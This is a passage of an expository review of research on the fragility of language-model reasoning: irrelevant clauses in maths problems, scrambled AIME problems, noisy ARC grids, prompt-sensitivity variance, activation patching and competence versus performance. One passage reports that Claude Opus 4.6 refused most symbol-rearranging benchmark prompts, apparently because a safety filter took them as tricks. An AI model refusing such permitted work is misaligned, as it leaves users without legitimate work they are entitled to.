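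The smaller drops are uncertain. Gemma's original score comes from only 100 problems, so its margin of error is about seven points, but the significance test treated the score as exact. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the drops are not statistically significant under the test recommended in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), which allows for uncertainty in both sets of problems.

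Irrelevant clauses had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the total of 190, but o1-mini subtracted them and answered 185. Across the whole set, such clauses lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.1% and that of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, from 92.7% to 77.4%. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models match patterns from their training data, where such details usually call for subtraction.

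*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a March 2026 rerun, attributes this drop largely to ambiguity. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released the problems with irrelevant clauses, so the rerun used a new set. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a clause for each of 1,000 problems, and 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 then judged which clauses were truly irrelevant and kept 117. On the unfiltered set of 945, GPT-4o showed almost the same drop as in 2024. On the filtered set of 117, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no loss.

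The GPT-4o snapshot dates from the time of the original paper, so progress in the models can't explain its improvement. Some of the rejected clauses were clearly relevant. In one, a later review changed three of a player's baskets from three-pointers to two-pointers, which should lower the points total.

The filter may also have made the test too easy, because other models can probably ignore a clause that GPT-5.5 easily recognises as irrelevant. A second model judging the same clauses would have kept 36% instead of 12%, although the losses on its selection were also indistinguishable from zero. Not every mistake in the original study can be blamed on ambiguity. One problem gives today's prices, asks what Liam should pay now, and adds that prices were 10% lower last year, but o1-preview calculated last year's total.

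Irrelevant text in a word problem is a different test from the confounding attributes in Raven's matrices. People rarely mention a number for no reason, so a solver has grounds to use any number in a word problem, but it has no such grounds to use an attribute whose values are random.

### Scrambled problems with the key attached

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues avoided ambiguity by making only changes that a solver can undo exactly. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, rearranged problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, in 13 ways. For nearly all of them, the prompt explains how to recover the original. Two of the changes write the text along a winding path through a grid. Here is how they would treat the words "find the value":

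```
Horizontal snake     Vertical snake
F I N D              F H E E
V E H T              I T V U
A L U E              N D A L
```

In the first grid, the text runs right, then left, then right again. In the second, it runs down the first column, up the second, and so on.

GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average across the 13 changes, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Open-weights models did far worse, with Qwen3-30B losing 47% and Nemotron-7B losing 53%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, which Golikov and colleagues attribute to its refusal to answer most of the prompts that involved rearranging symbols. A safety filter possibly misclassified these prompts as attempts to trick the model.

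The snakes are the part of this benchmark most like an ARC grid. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% with the horizontal snake and 65% with the vertical one, while Qwen3-30B scored 16% and about 1%. The vertical snake is probably harder for the same reason that vertical patterns are harder in a flattened grid.

GPT-5.4 handled these drastic changes better than the few typing errors in the other study. The scrambled problems keep every digit, and the prompt explains how to put the text back in order, so no information is lost. A typing error can destroy information, and nothing marks where it happened. The settings also differed, since Golikov and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort. They gave models up to 32,000 tokens and counted any answer that hit the limit as wrong, so some of the open models' failures may come from running out of tokens while unscrambling the text.

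### Separating the prompt from the difficulty of the task

A model may get half of its answers right because half of the questions are too hard for it, or because it answers every question correctly in only half of the possible wordings. Average accuracy is the same in both cases. Romanou and colleagues separate them with a standard result about variance. Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, D is the question and P is the version of the prompt:

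```
Var(Y)  =  Var_D( E_P[Y | D] )   +   E_D( Var_P[Y | D] )
           difficulty                sensitivity to the prompt
```

The first term measures how much questions differ in their average score across all versions. The second measures how much the score on a single question varies between versions, averaged over the questions. Take two invented models that each answer four questions in four wordings:

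| | Correct answers | Accuracy | Variance from difficulty | Variance from the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Two questions, in every wording | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Model B | Every question, in two wordings | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |

Romanou and colleagues applied this to six multiple-choice benchmarks. One of them, ARC, is a set of school science questions unrelated to Chollet's grids. The prompt accounted for about half of the variance in most open-weights models and for more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

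Despite these shares, the average losses were small. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 1.5 points across all the changes, and GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, lost 4.0. With typing errors and other changes to words, they lost 3.2 and 5.5 points respectively. Paraphrasing made almost no difference to Claude. It lowered the open-weights models' scores by at most a quarter of a point and often raised them slightly, but GPT-5 lost 5.0 points. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and it may have made some questions clearer. Trivial formatting sometimes mattered more than wording. Extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 8.2 points when the prompt included worked examples.

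Guessing could explain much of the gap between the large shares of variance and the small losses in accuracy. Suppose a model knows the answers to 30% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest, guessing anew for each wording. Its accuracy is 47.5%, close to that of the smaller open-weights models, and 53% of the variance comes from the prompt. Yet it still answers that 30% correctly under every wording. A high share therefore shows that answers are unstable, but not that rewording makes the model lose a skill.

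The method also assumes that a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. This is true of the open-weights models, because Romanou and colleagues compared the probabilities of the options directly. For GPT-5, some of the variance may come from ordinary differences between runs, which also make the consistency scores for rule induction harder to interpret.

### Where in the network do two versions part ways?

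Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, looked inside three small models for the point where a harmless change starts to matter. They paired 677 GSM8K problems with variants that have the same answer. In 341 pairs they replaced the names, and in 336 they rewrote the numbers, for example "$5" as "5 dollars". They counted a flip when a model solved the original but not the variant:

| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
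|---|---|---|---|
| Flips, new names (%) | 27.3 | 23.5 | 18.2 |
| Flips, rewritten numbers (%) | 63.1 | 43.8 | 39.6 |
| Average layer of first divergence, flipped pairs | 9.1 of 32 | 13.0 of 32 | 17.2 of 28 |
| Average layer of first divergence, other pairs | 11.6 of 32 | 14.7 of 32 | 19.5 of 28 |
| Flips repaired by patching | 3 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

A language model processes text in layers. Han and colleagues read off which token the model would predict if it stopped at each layer, and noted the layer where the predictions for the two versions first diverged. In flipped pairs this happened about two layers earlier on average. The difference is statistically significant but of little use for predicting flips. Given one flipped pair and one other pair, choosing the one that diverged earlier would identify the flipped pair only 54–61% of the time, against 50% by chance.

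Activation patching tests whether a failure has a particular location. It works like this:

1. Run the model on the original problem and save its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next.
2. Run it on the variant, but at one layer replace the activations for the altered words with the saved ones.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and check whether the correct answer returns.
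4. Repeat this for every layer.

In Llama, patching restored 43 of the 60 flipped answers that Han and colleagues examined, so the change seems to act through a narrow part of the network. In Mistral and Qwen, patching restored almost none, which suggests that the effects are spread across many layers. Attempts to repair the models also worked best in Llama, but even there the best method recovered only 12.2% of flips, compared with 7.2% in Qwen and 5.2% in Mistral.

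Switching off parts of the network also restored correct answers. For 29 of Qwen's 60 flips, disabling one component in a single layer was enough. The model was probably so near the boundary between a right and a wrong answer on many of these problems that almost any disturbance could change its answer from right to wrong or back. It seems unlikely that so many components exist only to cause errors.

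The flip rates need to be treated with caution. A flip rate of 63.1% means that Mistral solved at least 63.1% of the original problems, but Mirzadeh and colleagues measured only 39.7% and 56.2% on GSM8K for the versions released before and after this one. Even if the selected problems were easier and Mistral solved 75% of them, it would have kept the right answer on only 12% of them after a change as slight as "5 dollars". An error in the variants or the scoring may have contributed. Flips also count only answers that went from right to wrong, not the reverse. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that changing only the names usually left accuracy close to the original.

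### Can noisy worked examples help?

Noise in a prompt's worked examples can make a model more robust to noise in the question. In 2023, Zheng and Saparov altered the questions in multi-step reasoning problems, for instance by adding typing errors. Models handled the changes better when more of the worked examples contained similar alterations, apparently because the models learned from the examples what to ignore.

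Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, got the opposite result when they kept the test questions clean but put irrelevant or wrong steps in the worked solutions. Irrelevant steps lowered accuracy by 1.4–19.8%, and wrong steps lowered it more. In base-9 arithmetic, one wrong step reduced accuracy from 46.4% to 34.8%, and six reduced it to 6.2%. Models evidently imitate the reasoning in an example, so an example with a messy question can help if its solution handles the question correctly, but errors in the solution lower accuracy.

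However, examples that handle noise correctly don't always help. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models eight worked solutions that each ignored an irrelevant clause. Llama-3-8B did no better on new problems with such clauses, and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse.

Noisy examples are riskier in abstract puzzles than in word problems. The examples in a word-problem prompt mostly show how to answer, and a capable model can solve the problem without them. A puzzle's examples are the only source of its rule, so noise that helps the model learn to tolerate errors also removes some of the evidence it needs to find the rule. The same thing happens in rule induction when some of the examples are wrong.

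## Does fragility show that a model relies on surface statistics instead of rules?

Khandalkar and colleagues concluded from GPT-4o's failures on noisy grids that it relies on memorised patterns, and Mirzadeh and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from irrelevant clauses in mathematics problems. The argument behind such conclusions has two premises:

1. A solver that uses a rule gives the same answer when only the surface of a puzzle changes.
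2. The model's answers change when only the surface changes.

If both are true, the model does not use the rule. People usually add that it must rely on surface statistics, which are regularities in how inputs look, such as common symbols, orders and formats.

In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) expected a "genuine reasoner" to answer consistently when the names, activity and wording in a question changed. They gave 29 models 14,320 yes-or-no questions that varied in these ways, such as whether someone who will probably be at a party might be there. Most models leaned towards yes or towards no, whatever the question. Hasan and colleagues measured each model's accuracy separately on questions whose correct answer was yes and those whose correct answer was no, and used the lower figure as its score. Only nine models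 scored above chance.

Even in such simple questions, it can be hard to change the wording without changing the meaning. Writing the same negation in different ways, such as "Is it incorrect that…?" and "Is it not correct that…?", changed accuracy by up to 64 points. But as Hasan and colleagues acknowledge, someone who agrees with the statement might answer yes to "Is it not correct that…?"

In the noise studies, at least one premise is usually doubtful. When a demonstration contains an error, the evidence for the rule has changed as well as the surface. When a change does preserve the rule, a solver may still use the rule and make a mistake in applying it. How much a failure counts as evidence depends on how often each kind of solver would fail:

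```
odds of surface      odds of surface      P(answer changes | surface statistics)
statistics after  =  statistics before ×  ---------------------------------------
the failure          the failure          P(answer changes | rule, with mistakes)
```

In an invented example, heavy noise in every demonstration changes a surface-based solver's answers 95% of the time and a rule-based solver's 90% of the time. A changed answer is then only 1.06 times as likely to come from the surface-based solver, so it is almost no evidence of which kind of solver a model is. If swapping two colours in a short puzzle changes their answers 60% and 10% of the time, a changed answer is six times as likely to come from the surface-based solver. The same drop in accuracy can therefore be much stronger evidence in one experiment than in another.

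### A rule-based solver that one wrong cell can defeat

A simple program search uses only rules. It runs each candidate program on the demonstration inputs and keeps those that reproduce every output exactly. On clean demonstrations of the mirror task, it finds "mirror the grid from left to right". If someone changes one corner of the first output to a 6, the mirror program gets 17 of the 18 output cells right, and the search rejects it.

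The search then returns nothing, or it returns a more complicated program that treats the 6 as part of the rule and gets the test input wrong. It solves every clean puzzle but fails after one error, even though it was never trained on text and so has no surface statistics to rely on. A collapse in accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that a solver lacks rules.

What this search lacks is an assumption that outputs can contain errors. Suppose that each output cell is wrong with probability e, and that a wrong cell is equally likely to have any of the nine other colours. If a rule disagrees with d of the m output cells, the probability of seeing those outputs under the rule is

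```
likelihood = (1 − e)^(m − d) × (e/9)^d
```

With 100 cells and an error rate of 0.05, a true rule with 5 mismatches and a rival with 20 get these log-likelihoods:

```
true rule:   95 × ln(0.95) +  5 × ln(0.05/9)  ≈   −31
rival rule:  80 × ln(0.95) + 20 × ln(0.05/9)  ≈  −108
```

The difference of 77 means the data are about 3 × 10³³ times as probable under the true rule. Each extra mismatch divides the likelihood by 171. If e is zero, as in the exact search, both rules have a likelihood of zero and the solver can't rank one above the other.

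A solver doesn't need to know the error rate to choose between these two rules, because any value above 0 and below 0.9 favours the one with fewer mismatches. But it does need a reasonable estimate to resist a different kind of rival, the true rule plus a list of five exceptions. That rule fits all 100 cells. To compare it fairly with the plain rule, the solver has to count how many such lists exist. There are about 75 million ways to choose five cells and 9⁵ ways to colour them wrongly, which makes 4.4 trillion lists. If the solver considers the plain rule and the whole set of lists equally plausible beforehand, each single list starts with a penalty of ln(4.4 trillion), or 29.1:

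| Log score | Assumed error rate 0.001 | Assumed error rate 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| True rule, 5 mismatches | −45.6 | −30.8 |
| Rival rule, 20 mismatches | −182.2 | −108.0 |
| True rule plus five exceptions | −29.2 | −34.3 |

The plain rule is about 30 times as probable as the one with exceptions if the assumed error rate is 0.05, but the one with exceptions is far more probable if the rate is 0.001. A solver that considers errors very rare will therefore build them into its rule as exceptions, much as GPT-4 did with number lists. This can be sensible for a model that has mostly seen puzzles without errors.

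Even an ideal solver sometimes can't tell whether an unexpected value is a mistake or an exception to the rule. On the mirror task with the stray 6, an error rate of 0.05 gives the plain rule a score of −6.1 and the rule with one exception a score of −6.0. These scores are nearly equal, so eighteen cells are too few to show whether the 6 is a mistake.

Accounting for errors in the inputs takes a longer calculation, because the solver has to consider which input cells might be wrong and add up the probabilities. One wrong input cell can also have a much larger effect. If a corner cell sets the colour of a large shape, changing that cell makes the true rule disagree with the output at every cell of the shape.

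### Which failures on corrupted examples does this explain?

Every demonstration in the noisy ARC tasks contained errors, and GPT-4o's failure to assume that the grids were noisy could explain much of its collapse on them. Telling the model about the noise helped only slightly, which is some evidence against this explanation, but the wording was vague.

Rule-following doesn't explain every failure. In the experiments by Jiao and colleagues, one of the eight examples followed a different arithmetic operation from the rest, and most of the answers that went from right to wrong matched that operation. A solver that required a rule to fit every example would reject both operations, and one that tolerated errors would choose the operation with more examples, so neither would produce these answers. Something else must have influenced the models, perhaps the position or familiarity of the misleading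 example.

Experimenters can therefore learn more from the wrong answers than from the size of the drop.

### Rival explanations when the rule stays the same

Recolouring a grid or reordering an alphabet leaves no errors for the solver to allow for, so such changes are a better test of whether the model uses the rule. Even so, at least four other explanations could account for a drop in accuracy, and each predicts something different:

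| Explanation | Where accuracy should fall | What should restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation | When the change alters how the text splits into tokens | One token per cell in both versions |
| Prompt length | On any long puzzle, even one that only requires copying | Versions of equal length |
| Counting errors | On rules about order or distance | Code, or numbered positions |
| Misapplied rule | In the answer, though the model states the rule correctly | Running the stated rule as a program |
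| Surface statistics | On unfamiliar versions, with errors that follow the familiar pattern | Training on more varied examples |

Experiments often change several of these at once. For example, Nishat and colleagues enlarged the grids but kept the rules, which made the prompts longer and put more text between each cell and the one below it. Replacing digits with random words changes both the tokens and how familiar they are.

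Some explanations also overlap. Webb and colleagues restored much of GPT-4's accuracy on a shuffled alphabet by letting it run code, which supports the counting explanation. But a model may count well in the ordinary alphabet only because it has seen those letters in order so often, in which case surface statistics would explain the counting errors.

### Competence and performance

Psychologists and philosophers have long debated what to infer from failures like these. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge a speaker has, from performance, how the speaker uses it on a given occasion. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", and one who gets lost in a sentence with several nested clauses still knows the grammar but has run out of memory. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies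 the distinction to machines.

One objection is that this distinction can excuse any failure, because a defender can always attribute it to performance. Firestone describes two cases in which researchers avoided this problem by identifying a specific obstacle and removing it. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. Researchers suspected poor motor control, so they used a test that needed none and found that infants stare longer at objects that float without support, which showed that they did know something about gravity. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to talk, possibly because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers taught one of them, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead, and he still didn't learn its grammar. Each test could have shown either that the ability was present or that it was missing.

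Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe three kinds of obstacle for language models:

- **Extra demands of the task.** Models often judge grammar better when researchers compare the probabilities of "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" than when they ask which sentence is better. Answering a question about grammar is an additional skill.
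- **Too little computation.** One experimental model repeats an internal processing step a variable number of times before answering. With a few repetitions, it filled a gap in a sentence incorrectly, and with more it got the same sentence right.
- **Interference.** A small network trained on modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, like hours on a clock) can develop a general method while its memorised answers still spoil the results. Its accuracy on new sums improves once further training removes them.

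Millière and Rathkopf put the counting difficulty in letter-string puzzles under the first heading, and note that people can look back at the alphabet whenever they like. They also warn against treating a method as fake because people don't use it, and think it should be judged by whether it works on a wide range of new cases.

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests treating the probabilities a model gives to strings of text as its competence, and its answers to prompts as its performance. For abstract puzzles, an experimenter could compare the probability of the whole correct grid with the probability of the whole grid that a familiar shortcut would produce, even if the model writes neither. This would not remove every obstacle, since a model can also misread a long prompt.

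People's reasoning errors have led to a very similar dispute. *Reason and Rationality* describes a pessimistic interpretation that ordinary people lack the competence for many reasoning tasks and rely on simple heuristics. Critics of that view attribute many of the errors to performance. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks whether it is fair to excuse errors in people but count them against models. If any change in the answer proved that a solver had no rule, people would also be judged to have no rule. In the letter-string experiments by Lewis and Mitchell, complications such as doubled letters sharply lowered people's accuracy.

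### A wrong answer can be the right answer to another rule

The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a more basic problem using an invented operation, "quus", which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If someone has only added numbers below 57, their answers fit "plus" and "quus" equally well. If they then answer 5 to 68 + 57, they may have made a mistake in addition or applied "quus" correctly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* lists both difficulties, finite behaviour and systematic errors, among the objections to inferring a rule from what someone tends to answer.

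This problem arises in practice with grid puzzles. When Gemini 2.5 Pro used colour numbers to break ties, its rule was precise and fitted every demonstration, but it depended on an arbitrary feature of the text. The model could apply that rule perfectly and still give a different result when the grids are recoloured. An answer can therefore follow a rule and still rely on surface features.

For most practical purposes, the important question is whether the model's rule depends on features that the puzzle's designer considers irrelevant. Testing the model on more inputs and asking it to state its rule would both help answer this.

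### The best case for surface statistics

The errors models make, and the changes that cause them, are better evidence for the surface-statistics explanation than a drop in accuracy alone. Models often err towards something familiar, whereas random slips should produce more varied wrong answers. For example, they fall back on base-10 arithmetic when the examples use other rules, and on the ordinary alphabet when the prompt gives a different one. They are also often harmed by changes that people hardly notice, such as moving the blank in a digit matrix.

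Their other main point is that a network can get excellent scores on ordinary tests from token statistics alone. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, demonstrated this with networks that they trained from scratch. Each problem showed three arbitrary tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB, followed by two new tokens, and the network had to complete the new pattern. With made-up words:

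```
ABA    dax wug dax    fep lom ?    →  fep
ABB    dax wug wug    fep lom ?    →  lom
```

In one version of the training data, half of the tokens appeared only as A and the other half only as B, so a network could solve the problems by learning which token goes with which role. Networks trained this way did very well on new problems of the same kind. Li and Webb then reversed the roles, which leaves the ABA and ABB rules unchanged. Networks trained with just 100 different tokens and two rules failed on the reversed problems, as one would expect if they had learned token statistics instead of the pattern.

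This is about as clear a case as there can be for inferring reliance on surface statistics from fragility. The prompts are short and contain no errors, and the reversal specifically targets the shortcut, so the failure is hard to attribute to length or general difficulty.

The result may not carry over to large language models. In the same experiments, networks trained with more tokens passed the reversed test even when every training token had a fixed role. Commercial models train on far more varied text than any of these networks, which should make simple shortcuts less useful. Shortcuts can still work, though, especially for things that nearly always appear in the same order, like the alphabet.

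Results on new puzzles give the surface-statistics explanation some further support. GPT-5.4 produced 84.2% of the output grids on the public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks but only 31.0% on P-ARC, the 50 new tasks that Beger and colleagues made for *PotARCin*. Familiarity with the public tasks could explain part of this difference, but the new tasks are probably also harder, so it is unclear how much.

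### The rules behind correct answers

Asking a model for its rule as well as its output grid can show that it used a shortcut to reach a correct answer, or that it found the correct rule but still produced a wrong grid. Beger and colleagues examined the rules that three reasoning models stated for ConceptARC's 480 tasks. They classified each rule by hand as intended, unintended but consistent with the demonstrations, or incorrect.

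When the models read the grids as text and could run Python, o3 got 75.6% of the output grids right, slightly more than people (73%). About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people. The share was also about 27% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 19% for Claude Sonnet 4. The models' rules mentioned cells, rows and numbers more often than people's rules did, and objects and shapes less often.

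The gap between people and models is less certain than these figures suggest. For about 19% of the correct grids people produced, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those grids came from unintended rules, the human share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. It is unlikely that all of them did, but quite possible that some did. People also saw pictures while the models read digits, so only the models could be misled by the numbers that stood for colours. Beger and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether people would use the same shortcuts with text.

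With images, the results pointed the other way:

| Tasks with images, Python allowed (%) | Correct grid | Intended rule | Intended rule but wrong grid, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.2 | 40.0 | 10.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9 | 14.4 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8 | 23.5 | 17.7 |

The last column gives the smallest share consistent with the other two columns. Gemini must have stated the intended rule but produced the wrong grid on at least 17.7% of the tasks. Its 5.8% accuracy therefore understates how often it found the intended rule.

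These results depend on whether a model's stated rule describes how it got its answer. In more than 90% of the cases Beger and colleagues checked, the grid matched the stated rule, whether or not the grid was correct. A model could still find an answer one way and describe it another, but the match makes the rules useful evidence.

The models' rules also varied from run to run. In a smaller test, the researchers ran each model three times on 48 puzzles presented as text. The model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only 54–56% of the cases they could compare. A model might find the intended rule in one run and a shortcut in the next, so it may be better to ask how often it uses the intended rule than whether it does.

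### One rule, five tests

At low reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 got these results in the *PotARCin* tests on the 400 public training tasks, each run twice:

| Test | GPT-5.4, passed (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard test: produce the output grid | 84.2 |
| Write the rule as a program | 73.6 |
| Judge whether five pairs follow the rule | 83.8 |
| Invent a new pair | 77.2 |
| Repair a corrupted pair | 84.0 |
| Work back from an output to an input | 85.1 |
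| All five tests other than the standard one | 46.6 |

GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 46.6% of the tasks. If its results on the five tests were independent, it would have passed all five on 34.0%. If it either fully had each rule or completely lacked it, it could have passed all five on as many as 73.6%, its lowest score on any single test. The actual figure is about a third of the way from 34.0% to 73.6%. GPT-5.4 was clearly better at some rules than others, but it also failed many individual tests on rules it could use in other tests.

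Beger and colleagues also argue that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. As direct evidence, they point out that when a model's program was correct but its answer to another test was wrong, the program agreed with that answer only 21.1% of the time. But this figure was almost certain to be low, because a correct program follows the true rule and should nearly always disagree with a wrong answer.

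It is more useful to know how often such contradictions happen at all. The published counts for GPT-5.4 allow a rough calculation, limited to tasks where its program passed the original examples:

| Test | Answers | Wrong | Wrong and in conflict with its own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge a pair | 3,185 | 90 (2.8%) | 77 (2.4%) |
| Invent a new pair | 639 | 113 (17.7%) | 77 (12.0%) |
| Work back to an input | 639 | 80 (12.5%) | 28 (4.4%) |

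GPT-5.4 therefore contradicted its own program fairly often when it invented a pair, but rarely when it judged one. Many of the wrong inputs in the last test were consistent with its program, which suggests that the program passed the original examples without quite capturing the intended rule.

Even a real contradiction doesn't show that the model had inferred the rule and then misapplied it. Each test began in a new conversation, so the model had to infer the rule again without seeing its earlier program, and it may have succeeded in one conversation and failed in another. In a follow-up on 20 tasks where GPT-5.4 had passed everything, trying each of the five tests once exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials. Repeating a single test five times did so in 20.2%, so much of the inconsistency between tests also appears when the same test is repeated. Giving the model its own program before asking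 it to invent a pair would isolate mistakes in applying the rule.

The amount of computation also mattered. Claude Opus 4.6 passed all five tests on 37.6% of the tasks with a reasoning budget and on 21.8% without one, so the lower score underestimated what the model could do.

### Do language models contain anything like rules?

Researchers can also look for rules inside a network. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for them in Llama3-70B in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using the ABA and ABB patterns. They built the patterns from random English tokens, so the tokens' meanings and usual neighbours did not reveal the pattern. After two examples, the model completed 95% of new patterns correctly.

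They traced the model's answers to three groups of attention heads. *Symbol abstraction heads* in the early layers label each token with its role, A or B. *Symbolic induction heads* in the middle layers predict the next role, and *retrieval heads* in the later layers find the token with that role.

To test this account, Yang and colleagues used activation patching, the technique that Han and colleagues applied to reworded mathematics problems. They compared examples like "dax wug dax" and "wug dax dax", which end in the same token but give it role A in the first and role B in the second. When they copied the activity of the relevant heads from one prompt into the other, the model shifted towards the answer that fit the first prompt's pattern. Since the final token was the same, the heads must have carried information about its role.

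Switching off the most important heads quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. The researchers had to switch off almost all of the less important heads in the same layers to get the same effect. This is good evidence that the model solves these problems with something like variables, which a pure table of token statistics doesn't have.

However, the variables are not perfectly abstract, because the first two groups of heads also retain some information about which token they are processing. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why models reason better about some content than about other content with the same structure. If so, a model could use a rule and still be sensitive to the specific tokens in its input.

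The study's rules, ABA and ABB, are much simpler than most ARC rules, and its patching used only prompts that the model had answered correctly. The study therefore shows how Llama3-70B succeeds, but not what goes wrong when a change in the input makes it fail. Patching between a solved puzzle and a recoloured version that the model gets wrong would test that directly.

The evidence is weaker for grid puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues found that models represent tasks with the same operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, in similar ways even when the rules and scenes differ. Yet even their best model usually missed at least one of a task's ten test inputs. A model can represent the right operation and still choose the wrong objects or misplace them. Similar representations also don't show that the model uses them to produce its answer. Showing that would require an intervention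 like those performed on Llama3-70B.

This evidence makes it unlikely that large language models rely only on surface statistics. They seem to have some general mechanism for handling rules, but it is unreliable and affected by how familiar the content is.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

Four additions to a noise experiment would rule out many of the competing explanations. Ideally, researchers would use all four on the same puzzles:

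| If the main cause is… | Two clean runs | People given the same input | Ideal learner | Announcing the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary variation | Disagree as much as clean and noisy runs | Do well | Succeeds | No effect |
| Too little information | Mostly agree | Do badly | Fails | Little effect |
| No allowance for errors | Mostly agree | Do well once told | Succeeds | Large gain |
| Trouble with long strings | Mostly agree | Do badly with digits, better with pictures | Succeeds | Little effect |
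| Surface statistics | Mostly agree | Do well | Succeeds | Little effect, and errors follow familiar patterns |

Repeated clean runs provide the baseline for a consistency score. If two clean runs differed on 20% of 400 tasks, and a clean run and a noisy run differed on 30%, noise would account for roughly 10 of those 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

**People need the same input as the model**, including the same noise, instructions and worked examples. If the model gets a string of digits, some participants should get the digits and others the coloured grid. In a case Millière and Rathkopf describe, people had beaten language models at nested sentences, but only the people had received training and feedback. When the prompt included a few worked examples, the models did as well as people or better.

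**An ideal learner** shows whether the noisy puzzle still contains enough information to identify the rule. For the 400 public ARC training tasks, researchers already have a program for every rule. If the noise is in the outputs, they could run all 400 programs on the clean demonstration inputs, count the mismatches with the noisy outputs and calculate each program's likelihood with the formula above. This baseline would be somewhat too optimistic, because a real solver has to consider far more than 400 rules. But if even this learner couldn't identify the right program, failing the puzzle shouldn't count against a language model.

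Telling the model about the noise tests whether it fails because it treats every example as correct. The warning should give the error rate, specify whether the errors affect the inputs or outputs, and state that the test input is clean. Some puzzles without errors should include the warning too, because GPT-4o sometimes used a warning to justify keeping a bad rule. Without those puzzles, harm from the warning would look like harm from the noise.

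The puzzles should include changes to the rule as well as to the surface. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (Kim and Kim, 2026) recommends testing whether behaviour stays stable when the relevant relation is the same and changes when the relation does. A model that always copies the test input would look robust to a recoloured demonstration, but it would fail when the demonstrations changed from left-right flips to top-bottom flips.
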